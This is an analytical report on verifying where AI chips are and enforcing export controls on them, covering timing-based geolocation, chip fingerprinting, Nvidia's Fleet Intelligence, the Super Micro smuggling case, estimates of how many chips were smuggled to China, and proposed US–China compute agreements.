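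That example optimistically assumes that no smuggled chip passes. Avellar and Grunewald warn that the timing check can be evaded by interfering with the network or taking control of landmark servers. They recommend combining it with a registry that ties each chip to a particular place. They would use the timing check mainly as a first alarm, followed by video or physical inspections when something looks wrong.

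### Chips that cannot reply

The check works only on a chip that is installed, switched on and connected to a network. A chip in a shipping container or warehouse cannot reply, so the method cannot locate chips between the factory and the data center. Diversion often happens in that period, as chips pass through distributors and resellers. If a register also listed each chip's expected start date, BIS could eventually notice that a chip had never replied, but that might be months after it was smuggled.

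Some honest owners keep their computers off the internet, as armed forces do for secret work and some banks and hospitals do for sensitive data. Their chips would not reply, just as stolen ones would not. The owner could install a landmark server inside the isolated network, but BIS would then have to verify that server's location. The owner could instead open a narrow connection to the outside for the replies, but this would make the network somewhat less secure.

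Even weekly replies show only where a chip was when it sent them. James Scott's comparison of the cadastral map to a still photograph of a river also applies here, though officials could check a chip's location every hour at little extra cost.

### Tests on rented machines

Few researchers have published tests of this method on AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has worked on H100s, but they do not give distances or error rates.

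In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) took the position of a customer who rents a chip over the internet and wants to know whether it is where the provider claims. Because such a customer often can't access the chip's built-in key, they timed the machine from public landmarks and used a separate program to identify the chip.

In their first attempt, they sent messages to 48 landmarks from a rented machine whose declared location was Sofia, Bulgaria, and got timings from 30. The tightest bound, from a reply of about 32 ms, showed only that the machine was within 3,168 km of a landmark. They then tested the timings against decoy locations and ruled out nine, including Sydney and New York, but not Reykjavik. The paper reports this as nine out of eleven, although it lists only ten decoys and the true site.

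They did much better when they timed the machines from outside, using RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices with published locations. With 167 of these devices, they placed a machine containing a V100, an older Nvidia chip, within 270 km of its declared site. With 169, they placed a machine containing a B200 within 44 km. They rejected all 11 decoys both times.

The B200 result was more precise because a landmark happened to be closer. The nearest one got a reply in 0.79 ms, which puts the chip within 79 km of it. The tightest bound for the V100 was 298 km. To get results as precise as the B200's, a government would need a landmark server within several dozen kilometers of each cluster of data centers.

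One of the 169 landmarks recorded a reply in under a millisecond, which was impossible from its listed location. The researchers attributed this to a mistake in the listing and discarded the measurement. They could spot the error because the measurement conflicted with those from the other 168 landmarks. A government with only three or four servers in a region would find such an error much harder to notice, so landmark servers would need periodic inspection.

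The perfect score against decoys is less impressive than it sounds because most of the decoys in the Sofia test were on other continents, and a bound of a few thousand kilometers is enough to rule out Sydney for a machine in Bulgaria. The distances of 44 and 270 km are better evidence of what the method can do. The results support the arithmetic of the distance bound, but they do not test the full procedure, because the landmarks timed each machine's network connection rather than a reply signed by the chip. Also, no one was trying to deceive the researchers, who note that an uncooperative host could cut the power.

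### Identifying a chip by its physical fingerprint

A signed reply proves a chip's identity only while the key stays secret. Nvidia did not design its key storage to withstand an expert attacker who has the chip in a laboratory, and anyone who extracted a key could pass off another device's replies as the chip's. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying the chip by tiny differences that arise in manufacturing.

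An H200 contains 132 processing units that work in parallel. The researchers' program has all of them repeatedly add one to a shared counter, and records the order in which they do it. Small physical differences affect this order, so each chip produces its own pattern. A number called a seed determines how long each unit waits before it starts. A new seed produces a new pattern, so nobody can pass the next check by repeating an old answer. The manufacturer would record each chip's patterns for many seeds before selling it, and a landmark server would later send the chip one of those seeds and compare the result with the recorded pattern.

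Tee and Happel tried this on 24 rented H200s, with two seeds and ten runs per seed on each chip, for a total of 480 runs. They treated eight of every ten runs as the manufacturer's record and matched the other two against it. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time. Taking the better match of two runs identified it every time (95 percent confidence interval: 98.5 to 100 percent).

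Alpay and Alpay used a different fingerprint, based on how long each processing unit takes to reach different parts of the chip's memory. One chip's fingerprint stayed almost unchanged through six hours at full load. The method also distinguished perfectly between two chips, but these were different models, which are easier to tell apart than 24 H200s.

Twenty-four chips is a very small sample for a method that might have to cover a million. The more chips on the list, the more likely two of them will have similar fingerprints. Tee and Happel also have yet to show that a fingerprint survives shipping, restarts and changes in temperature, or that nobody could imitate a chip well enough to pass the server's check.

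Timing may be the hardest problem. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, which the server has to subtract from the total reply time to calculate a distance. If the running time varied by only 1 percent, the uncertainty would be 29 ms, or 2,900 km, which is more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel recognize that the running time must be steady and hard to speed up, but they do not report how much it varied. Until someone shows that the running time is very stable, a fingerprint can confirm which chip replied but provides little information about its location.

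The recording would also slow production a little. A weekly check over five years, with a new seed each time, needs 260 seeds. At eight runs per seed, as in the test, the manufacturer would spend about an hour and 40 minutes on each chip. Chips already sold would have no record unless their owners cooperated.

A register can treat any two H100s as the same, but fingerprinting depends on the small irregularities that standardization failed to remove.

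### What the check would cost

The IAPS report estimates, in figures that Avellar and Grunewald repeat, that the firmware (the low-level software that runs a chip) would cost less than $1 million to develop and the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million chips, the servers would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year, a trivial amount for chips that sell for tens of thousands of dollars. The CNAS plan to have owners mail in randomly chosen chips would cost about as much as the upper estimate for the servers but would inspect only a small sample, whereas the servers could time every connected chip.

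These estimates do not include the staff needed to investigate the failures, and BIS is already short-staffed. IAPS thinks a software-only version is feasible in the near future, so owners could add the check to some chips they already have, but smugglers would not install it.

Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five kinds of location check: physical inspections, mailed-in chips, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, explained the results in an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?* The researchers asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and concluded that only physical inspections and timing currently met all four conditions. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and physical inspections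 never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did.

The simulated result on cost is strong, but simulations cannot show how smugglers would respond. Feldgoise said that the extra trouble would deter some smuggling but that nobody can know how much. Feldgoise added that timing has serious limitations and that inspections should supplement it. Avellar and Grunewald rate mailing in chips as highly effective, but the CSET researchers thought that method was not secure enough.

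Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which corresponds to about a third of a millisecond in reply time. That is easily accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from the nearest parts of Malaysia, although the November rule requires a license for each country. The method could never confirm a street address in a register.

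### Nvidia's own tracking software

Nvidia has built a version of this system, called Fleet Intelligence, which was at first optional for customers. The software locates chips using communication delays and data from the customer's servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald add that Nvidia runs the servers that measure the delays, and that location checking would reportedly arrive first on its Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

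The software has since become less optional. In the fall of 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud companies there had to join a monitoring program to qualify as official Nvidia partners. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) based outside the United States. They would use it to verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits. Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

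Fleet Intelligence is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), but Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia did not say when the requirement would begin. The tool covers just over 100,000 chips so far, less than a fifth of the H100s that Nvidia expected to ship in 2023 alone.

The requirement also depends on the type of customer. "Neocloud" is a trade term with no settled definition, and it would not usually cover a foreign manufacturer, university or trading company that buys the same servers. Nvidia can enforce its terms most easily against companies that want to buy from it again. A trading company that buys once and resells the servers would lose little if Nvidia revoked its partner status.

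Fleet Intelligence also leaves the records with private companies. Nvidia runs the system, and its customers produce the evidence when BIS audits them. BIS gets access to location data without building a network, but Nvidia has the same conflict of interest as it would in keeping a chip register. If BIS or an independent body ran some of the landmark servers, it could check Nvidia's results against its own.

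### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some kind of tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, that version would have required high-performance AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" before export, and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the House version in March 2026.

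The committee's text would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on covered chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" to a destination of concern. A timing check suits that wording because it can show that a chip is outside China without showing exactly where it is.

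But the act does not require timing. Rehman points out that timing is one of about four options, that Commerce would choose among them, and that any one would be enough. The other options include on-site audits and company attestations, which here are written rather than cryptographic assurances that a company still controls its chips. The act could therefore take full effect without anyone timing a chip. Rehman also complains that the deadlines are longer than in the 2025 version, though Commerce could act before they run out.

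The requirement limits Commerce to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law, so if timing does not count as feasible on that day, Commerce will have to rely on the other options. Nvidia's trade association has called the mandates "potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes it much harder to argue that no location check is feasible, at least for recent chips in connected data centers.

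The act's supporters have tried to pass it as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress has enacted every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that the Chinese government had condemned the move to add the act and two other export control measures to that bill. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three measures, wants exported chips tagged "so we can tell what country" they go to (quoted in Faisal). By December 4, House and Senate leaders had agreed, with the approval of the Senate Banking Committee chair, to include the act. They expected to release the defense bill's text within days, but Congress had not yet voted on the final package.

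## The Super Micro case and the scale of chip smuggling

A landmark server cannot measure the response time of a chip that is switched off in a warehouse, so officials must send someone to check whether it is there. In March 2026, US prosecutors alleged that smugglers had prepared for such visits. The case concerned servers that Super Micro, an American company, had built with Nvidia chips.

### Three defendants and $2.5 billion

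The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the indictment. It refers to Super Micro only as "the U.S. Manufacturer," but one defendant is Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded the company, sat on its board and was a senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer." Prosecutors charged all three with conspiring to violate export control law, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and with conspiring to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, which carry up to five years each.

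Prosecutors allege that an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at the defendants' direction between 2024 and 2025. That figure covers all of these purchases, though news reports often give it as the value of the smuggled goods. The indictment alleges that most of these servers went to China, but the Justice Department gives a value for the diverted servers only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went there without a license.

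Prosecutors say that when Super Micro's compliance staff audited a warehouse in August 2025, non-working replicas were used in place of servers that had already been shipped to China. They say replicas were used again for a later Commerce Department inspection.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate the export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The court will sentence Sun in September 2027. Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw's trial was due to begin in November 2026, but Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) gives a new date of March 2027. Liaw and Chang are presumed innocent.

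Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. The company says it is cooperating, and in August it announced that an inquiry led by its board had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company has since disclosed a grand jury subpoena about the indictment and its compliance program.

### What a matching label proves

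A serial-number label connects a server to its entry in a list. It is the easiest part of the server to check, since an inspector can read hundreds of labels in a day without opening or switching on anything. But the label is itself a record, so an inspector who compares it with the list is only comparing two records, which can match even when the server is in another country. Beckmann could count trees by counting nails because nobody had a reason to hammer the nails into anything else, whereas smugglers have a very good reason to put labels on things that aren't servers.

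This is Scott's gap between facts on paper and facts on the ground. The Russian peasants who registered compact farms but went on plowing scattered strips did not expect an inspection, whereas the alleged conspirators arranged what the inspector would see.

Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the indictment that inspectors should confirm that the equipment works and examine labels for tampering. They suggest checking serial numbers first, then switching the chip on and having it prove its identity by attestation, which a replica can't do because it has no secret key.

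Inspectors would not need to test many servers. If half of those in a warehouse were replicas, testing seven at random would find at least one replica with a probability of 1 − 0.5^7, or more than 99 percent. If all were replicas, one test would be enough. Powering the servers for a test could be difficult, however. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, more than an ordinary wall socket supplies, so an inspector might have to bring a power source or have the chosen servers taken to a data center.

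### Papers, cameras and visits

Avellar and Grunewald rate four ways of inspecting chips or their paperwork. A check rated "high" would be difficult for even a well-funded, state-backed smuggler to evade. A sophisticated smuggler could evade a check rated "medium", and a moderately resourced smuggler acting alone could evade one rated "low".

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Rating |
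|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | The papers for a sample of chips agree with one another | Whether the papers are true | Low |
| Fixed cameras | The equipment in view has not moved | Whether it works, and whether the video is genuine | Medium |
| Live video walkthrough | Staff can show the auditor any rack the auditor names | Whether the video is genuine, and what happens after the call | Medium |
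| On-site inspection | The equipment is in the building that day, and works if the inspector tests it | Where it goes afterward | High |

In a document check, an auditor picks chips at random and follows each one from the export license and invoice through the carrier's tracking data to the warehouse's receiving log. The carrier's data are the most useful because the carrier is usually neither the buyer nor the seller. Software could do much of the reading, so the check would be cheap to repeat. But Avellar and Grunewald would limit it mainly to direct sales by American companies and their subsidiaries, because chips are hard to follow through foreign resellers.

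Fixed cameras work continuously. Each would hold a digital certificate proving which camera recorded the video, and each would be in view of another, so that anyone who tampered with one would be filmed by the other. In a walkthrough, an employee carries a camera around the building while the auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. The instructions are meant to expose prerecorded or AI-generated video, which Avellar and Grunewald consider a serious threat to both methods.

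Two researchers based these ratings on their own judgment and did not test the methods. The "high" rating for on-site inspection seems right if the inspector switches equipment on, but too generous if the inspector only reads labels. The Super Micro case also gives some support for using cameras. According to the Justice Department, surveillance cameras recorded people preparing the replicas before the Commerce Department's inspection. A camera can record what happens in a warehouse on the days before and after an inspector's visit of a few hours, but this helps only if someone other than the owner controls the recordings.

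### Knowing how many chips to look for

An inspector who doesn't know how many chips to expect can't tell whether any are missing. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to receive an inventory with serial numbers before they arrive, and to compare it with what exporters told BIS.

Comparing the number of chips a company has imported with the number found at its sites can reveal chips that are unaccounted for. *Diversion and resale* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, cites Bloomberg reporting that the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia had found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips at the company's sites. The difference of about 50,000 gives investigators a specific discrepancy to ask about, but it does not prove smuggling, because chips can be in transit,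 in storage or at a site that nobody visited.

Even a rough expectation of how many chips a site should hold can help. Avellar and Grunewald point out that an inspector who expects a very large number of chips, and finds a building that could not hold them, knows they are not all there without checking serial numbers. The Super Micro indictment similarly alleges that the Southeast Asian company could not have stored or used all the servers it was buying. Someone could have checked this before visiting the warehouse by comparing the company's orders with its floor space and power supply.

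A good list was not enough in that case, however. Super Micro presumably knew how many servers it had sold to the company, and its auditors could have found the right number of labeled objects. Checking the count against a list can reveal missing servers, but auditors can detect replicas only by testing the equipment.

### How many chips reach China

CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips to China during 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The estimate comes from a model of two smuggling routes rather than a count of chips. One route is through small shell companies that buy from resellers, and the other is through cloud companies that buy in bulk and send on part of what they receive. CNAS did not know how many such companies there were or how much each had bought, so it gave each unknown a range based on news reports. It then drew a random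 value from every range, calculated the total, and repeated this many times. The 140,000 figure is the median of those totals.

They also found some direct evidence in China, where a partial search of three online marketplaces turned up 132 listings for export-controlled chips. Sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but the researchers called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Some sellers may have been advertising the same chips, or chips they did not have.

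Epoch AI published a larger estimate in April 2026, covering 2024 and 2025 together. In one calculation, it added up alleged cases of chips being diverted from legitimate supply chains and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents. In the other, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each sold and allowed for chips that never passed through a dealer, which gave about 700,000. Epoch combined the two into a central estimate of 660,000, about a third of China's total AI compute.

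Epoch AI also compared its figures with those of CNAS and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, who had extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. The researchers were 90 percent confident that the true numbers lay within the ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
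| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

CNAS's figure of 140,000 counts chips smuggled in 2024, while Epoch AI's 660,000 measures the computing power smuggled over 2024 and 2025, in H100-equivalents. Converting chips into H100-equivalents lowers CNAS's 2024 figure by a quarter, because CNAS assumed that many of the chips were older A100s. It raises Epoch AI's total by two-fifths, because Epoch AI thought that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were of the newer Blackwell generation. For 2024 alone, CNAS's chip count is 136,000 and Epoch AI's is 169,000, which is close given how little either group could observe.

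The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share inputs. ChinaTalk's figures start from CNAS's, and Epoch AI's resale model uses CNAS's ranges for the number of dealers and their sales. For 2024, those ranges are 38 to 150 dealers, each selling from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. Both extremes are unlikely, but they show why the estimates are so wide.

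Epoch AI's combined range is also narrower than the range from either of its calculations because, as the researchers acknowledge, they averaged the two sets of simulated results. The narrower range would be a real gain in precision if the calculations rested on independent evidence, but some of the same chips probably appear in both.

### What known cases leave out

The alleged diversions on Epoch AI's list total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and Super Micro and Megaspeed account for 89 percent of them. If investigators found all the missing Megaspeed chips in a warehouse in Malaysia, the total would fall by two-fifths. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of those chips reached China.

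The larger uncertainty is how much smuggling nobody has detected. Suppose 200,000 of the H100-equivalents in known cases reached China. If investigators and journalists had detected 80 percent of all smuggling, the true total would be 250,000, but if they had detected 10 percent, it would be two million. Epoch AI's main text gives this range of 10 to 80 percent, with a middle value of 25 percent that is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody has measured the rate for chips.

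A rise in arrests or seizures would not settle the matter either, because it could mean more smuggling or better policing. In August 2026, Taiwan charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, with illegally exporting AI servers to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). Constantin reported that US prosecutors charged a California man in the fall with sending China $300 million worth of servers. These cases may concern sales made years earlier. BIS had stopped Super Micro's shipments to the Southeast Asian company long before the indictment became public, so officials may now know of other cases that outside researchers cannot count.

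Known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. All the cases on Epoch AI's list went through middlemen, who have to find customers and so leave traces that a journalist can follow. A Chinese company that arranged its own supply would leave fewer traces. A random sample of registered chips, such as the mailed-in chips that CNAS proposed, would give a much better estimate of the scale of smuggling because it would not depend on where investigators chose to look.

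None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI counted only hardware that had physically entered China. Renting chips abroad was mostly legal for Chinese companies until November 2026.

### What Nvidia concedes

On December 3, 2026, Jensen Huang, who had returned as Nvidia's chief executive, testified to the Senate Banking Committee. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (quoted in Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were being smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

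Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls and had not knowingly diverted anything. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reported that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain. Huang said Nvidia was still investigating Megaspeed and had found no proof of smuggling, but that Megaspeed had blocked some attempts at inspection, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Justice Department is also investigating Megaspeed.

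Nvidia can admit that its chips were smuggled and still deny that it broke the law. Avellar and Grunewald explain that a chip designer or server builder is not responsible for what a reseller does with its products unless it has "knowledge" that the reseller means to divert them. The legal question is therefore what Nvidia's staff knew or chose not to find out, and a count of missing chips cannot show that.

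The senators were unconvinced, and Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of having "repeatedly lied" to the public and to investors to justify sales to China (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee also asked about an undisclosed relationship between Huang and a former Megaspeed executive. Whether or not the accusations are true, that relationship is a good reason for someone other than Nvidia to count Megaspeed's chips.

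Since Huang's admission, the debate has shifted from whether smuggling happens to how much occurs, and estimates of the amount still differ severalfold.

### What BIS has to spend

BIS had a budget of $191 million in mid-2025, including about $55 million for enforcement. CNAS found that the enforcement budget had shrunk after inflation, even though BIS had taken on far more work since 2022, including controls on exports to Russia and the rules on AI chips. The White House asked for $313 million for 2026 and $450 million for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even the larger sum would not fully close the gap, and note that BIS also relies on outdated technology.

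The servers that allegedly went to China in those few weeks of 2025 were worth more than nine times BIS's annual enforcement budget. CNAS made a similar comparison with smugglers' profits, which it estimated at about $140 million from three reported cases. These comparisons show what smugglers can afford, but not how much enforcement would be enough, because an agency doesn't need a budget as large as the value of the goods smuggled. The budget per chip is a more useful measure. If there were a million controlled chips abroad and BIS spent its whole enforcement budget on them, it would have $55 a year for each. BIS also has to police exports of machine tools, aircraft parts and many other goods.

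Staff are even scarcer in the places that matter most. In 2023, a single BIS export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS may have added officers since, but the November rule requires licenses for four countries in that region, and any applicant might need a visit. Avellar and Grunewald propose reserving on-site inspections for high-risk exports and letting BIS accredit private auditors to make some visits.

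Private auditors would add visits, but the Super Micro case suggests that the number of visits was not the main problem. The Southeast Asian company received at least two, one from its supplier and one from the government. The supplier's audit was also weak because two of the three defendants held senior positions at the supplier. An auditor who answers to BIS would be more independent, though less so if the inspected company chose and paid the auditor.

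BIS could also learn more from the warehouse workers, drivers and clerks needed to move hundreds of servers, some of whom will know things that appear in no register. CNAS recommended paying whistleblowers a share of the resulting fines, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for financial crimes. CNAS calculated that tips under the commission's program had led to between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. It also estimated that several of the chip smuggling cases reported in 2024 could each have brought a penalty of over $200 million, more than BIS's budget at the time. A bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill to create such a program in April 2025.

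## Plans to account for nearly all AI chips under an international agreement

BIS has to guess how many smuggled chips are in China, because the Chinese government has no reason to help it count them. Two groups of AI researchers have proposed agreements under which the United States and China would inspect each other's data centers and account for nearly all the world's AI chips. The agreements are meant to control the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. Both groups fear superintelligence could lead to human extinction if companies build it before anyone knows how to make it safe.

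*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would stop this work for as long as necessary, possibly for decades. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would slow the work down. The group calls the plan a recommendation rather than a prediction. It is written as a story in which the two governments strike a deal and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

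Neither agreement is close to adoption. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with him, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

### A limit of 16 chips

MIRI's draft would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. These thresholds are examples that negotiators could change, but the upper one is a hundredth of the size at which Biden's order required developers to report a run.

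To enforce the limits, the agreement would ban anyone from keeping more than about 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40 percent of peak speed, they perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second, so they would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and almost five years to reach 10^24. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore complete a run that needed approval, but the chips would probably become obsolete before a prohibited run finished. By comparison, the November rule on remote access lets Chinese customers use about 760 H100s before a data center needs a license.

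Owners would have to report their chips. Scher and colleagues do not think reports would be enough, because each country would assume the other was hiding chips. Intelligence agencies and police in member countries would also look for chips, using supply chain records, electricity consumption, tips from whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which one party can demand when it suspects another. The coalition would track new chips from the few factories that make them.

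At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips in monitored facilities. They would have to determine whether the chips were running existing models, which the agreement allows, or training new ones. A technical body would coordinate the work, and the United States and China could also make their own checks. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will eventually make inspections less intrusive.

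The agreement would also restrict research, because better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls to a third each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year to be as protective, and to less than one after three. Enforcing a limit that low would require governments to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible. They would rather interview AI researchers and encourage whistleblowers to report forbidden work. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

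If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could then disrupt its AI projects by other means. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this might be too slow, because a country that openly left the agreement would still have its chips and could start training at once. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them might delay such training by a decade or more, but people would lose the AI services they already use.

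### Plan A's audited data centers

Alexander wrote some of Plan A, and his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A* describes how it would track chips. The two governments would order the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and each would send auditors to check. They would find most existing chips in data centers too large to hide, and trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Nearly all the chips would then move to licensed data centers, or "whitesites," which the other country's auditors could inspect.

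The auditors would make sure that monitoring equipment was in place and that nobody had tampered with it. Alexander thinks this equipment would take one or two years to get ready, and has recommended grants to organizations working on it.

Each country would still regulate its own companies, but AI developers would have to publish how they train their models, and a public website would show in real time what their research data centers were doing. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that monthly audits would be riskier, because a company could do a lot between visits and could disguise dangerous work as harmless. Public logs would also let rival companies and academics look for problems. The chip registers proposed for export control would all show the public less.

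The plan's response to a serious breach is "mutually assured compute destruction," by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Each country would be able to destroy the data centers the other had built since the deal. Each country's new chips might stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the other. The countries could also build in places the other could easily reach, such as Mongolia for American data centers and Canada for Chinese ones. For lesser disputes, they would use tariffs and other ordinary pressure.

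Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains why Plan A needs such a drastic remedy. Companies would keep adding chips during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, the race to superintelligence would be much faster and more dangerous than if there had been no deal. It is unclear whether the threat would work. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo, suggested that both governments might spare the data centers because their economies had come to depend on them. Kokotajlo agreed that this was a worry.

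| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Halt progress toward superintelligence | Delay superintelligence until about 2040 |
| What companies declare | Their chips, and training runs above 10^22 FLOP | Their chips, large data centers and training methods |
| Who inspects | A joint body, plus the US and China separately | Each country's auditors in the other's data centers, and the public through logs |
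| AI research | Restricted | Published |
| Response to a breach | Diplomacy and sanctions, then disruption | Diplomacy and tariffs, then destruction of new data centers |

### The chips that nobody finds

According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, though no government has tried. The plan's supplement on covert projects gives a median estimate of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents that China could secretly divert if it began a year before the deal and the United States enforced the rules competently. That is 0.75 percent of the roughly 200 million that the authors expect to exist by early 2029. They are 80 percent confident that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute. Their intuitions differed, and they remain quite uncertain.

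If governments find a share *c* of *N* chips, (1 − *c*) × *N* remain unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25 percent of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. If governments found 98.5 percent of that total, 0.015 × 20 million, or 300,000 H100-equivalents, would remain. If Google's share were 23 or 27 percent instead, the remainder would be about 326,000 or 278,000.

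Finding 98.5 percent of the chips is harder than it sounds, because some are harder to find than others. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute. Officials could probably count those 14 million H100-equivalents without much trouble. The 300,000 that officials could miss would then all be among the other 6 million, so they would have to find 95 percent of those.

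Smuggled chips would be the hardest to account for. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled to China. That is 3.3 percent of 20 million, more than twice the remainder that Plan A allows for. Even if officials found every other chip in the world, they would still need to find more than half of the smuggled ones. Alexander also makes the much stronger claim that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5 percent of China's own chips under audit. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's total, China has about 2 million H100-equivalents and could hide only 30,000 of them. American officials would then have to account for more than 95 percent of the smuggled chips. China might declare them as part of the deal, but Nvidia's customer records would not show whether China had declared them all.

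The remainder also grows with the world's stock of chips. The table shows how long a run of 10^26 FLOP would take at 40 percent of peak speed if one project controlled all the missing chips.

| World stock (H100-equivalents) | Source of the figure | 1.5 percent | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | Epoch AI's estimate | 300,000 | 10 days |
| 100 million | Forecast for December 2027 | 1.5 million | 2 days |
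| 200 million | Plan A's scenario for early 2029 | 3 million | 1 day |

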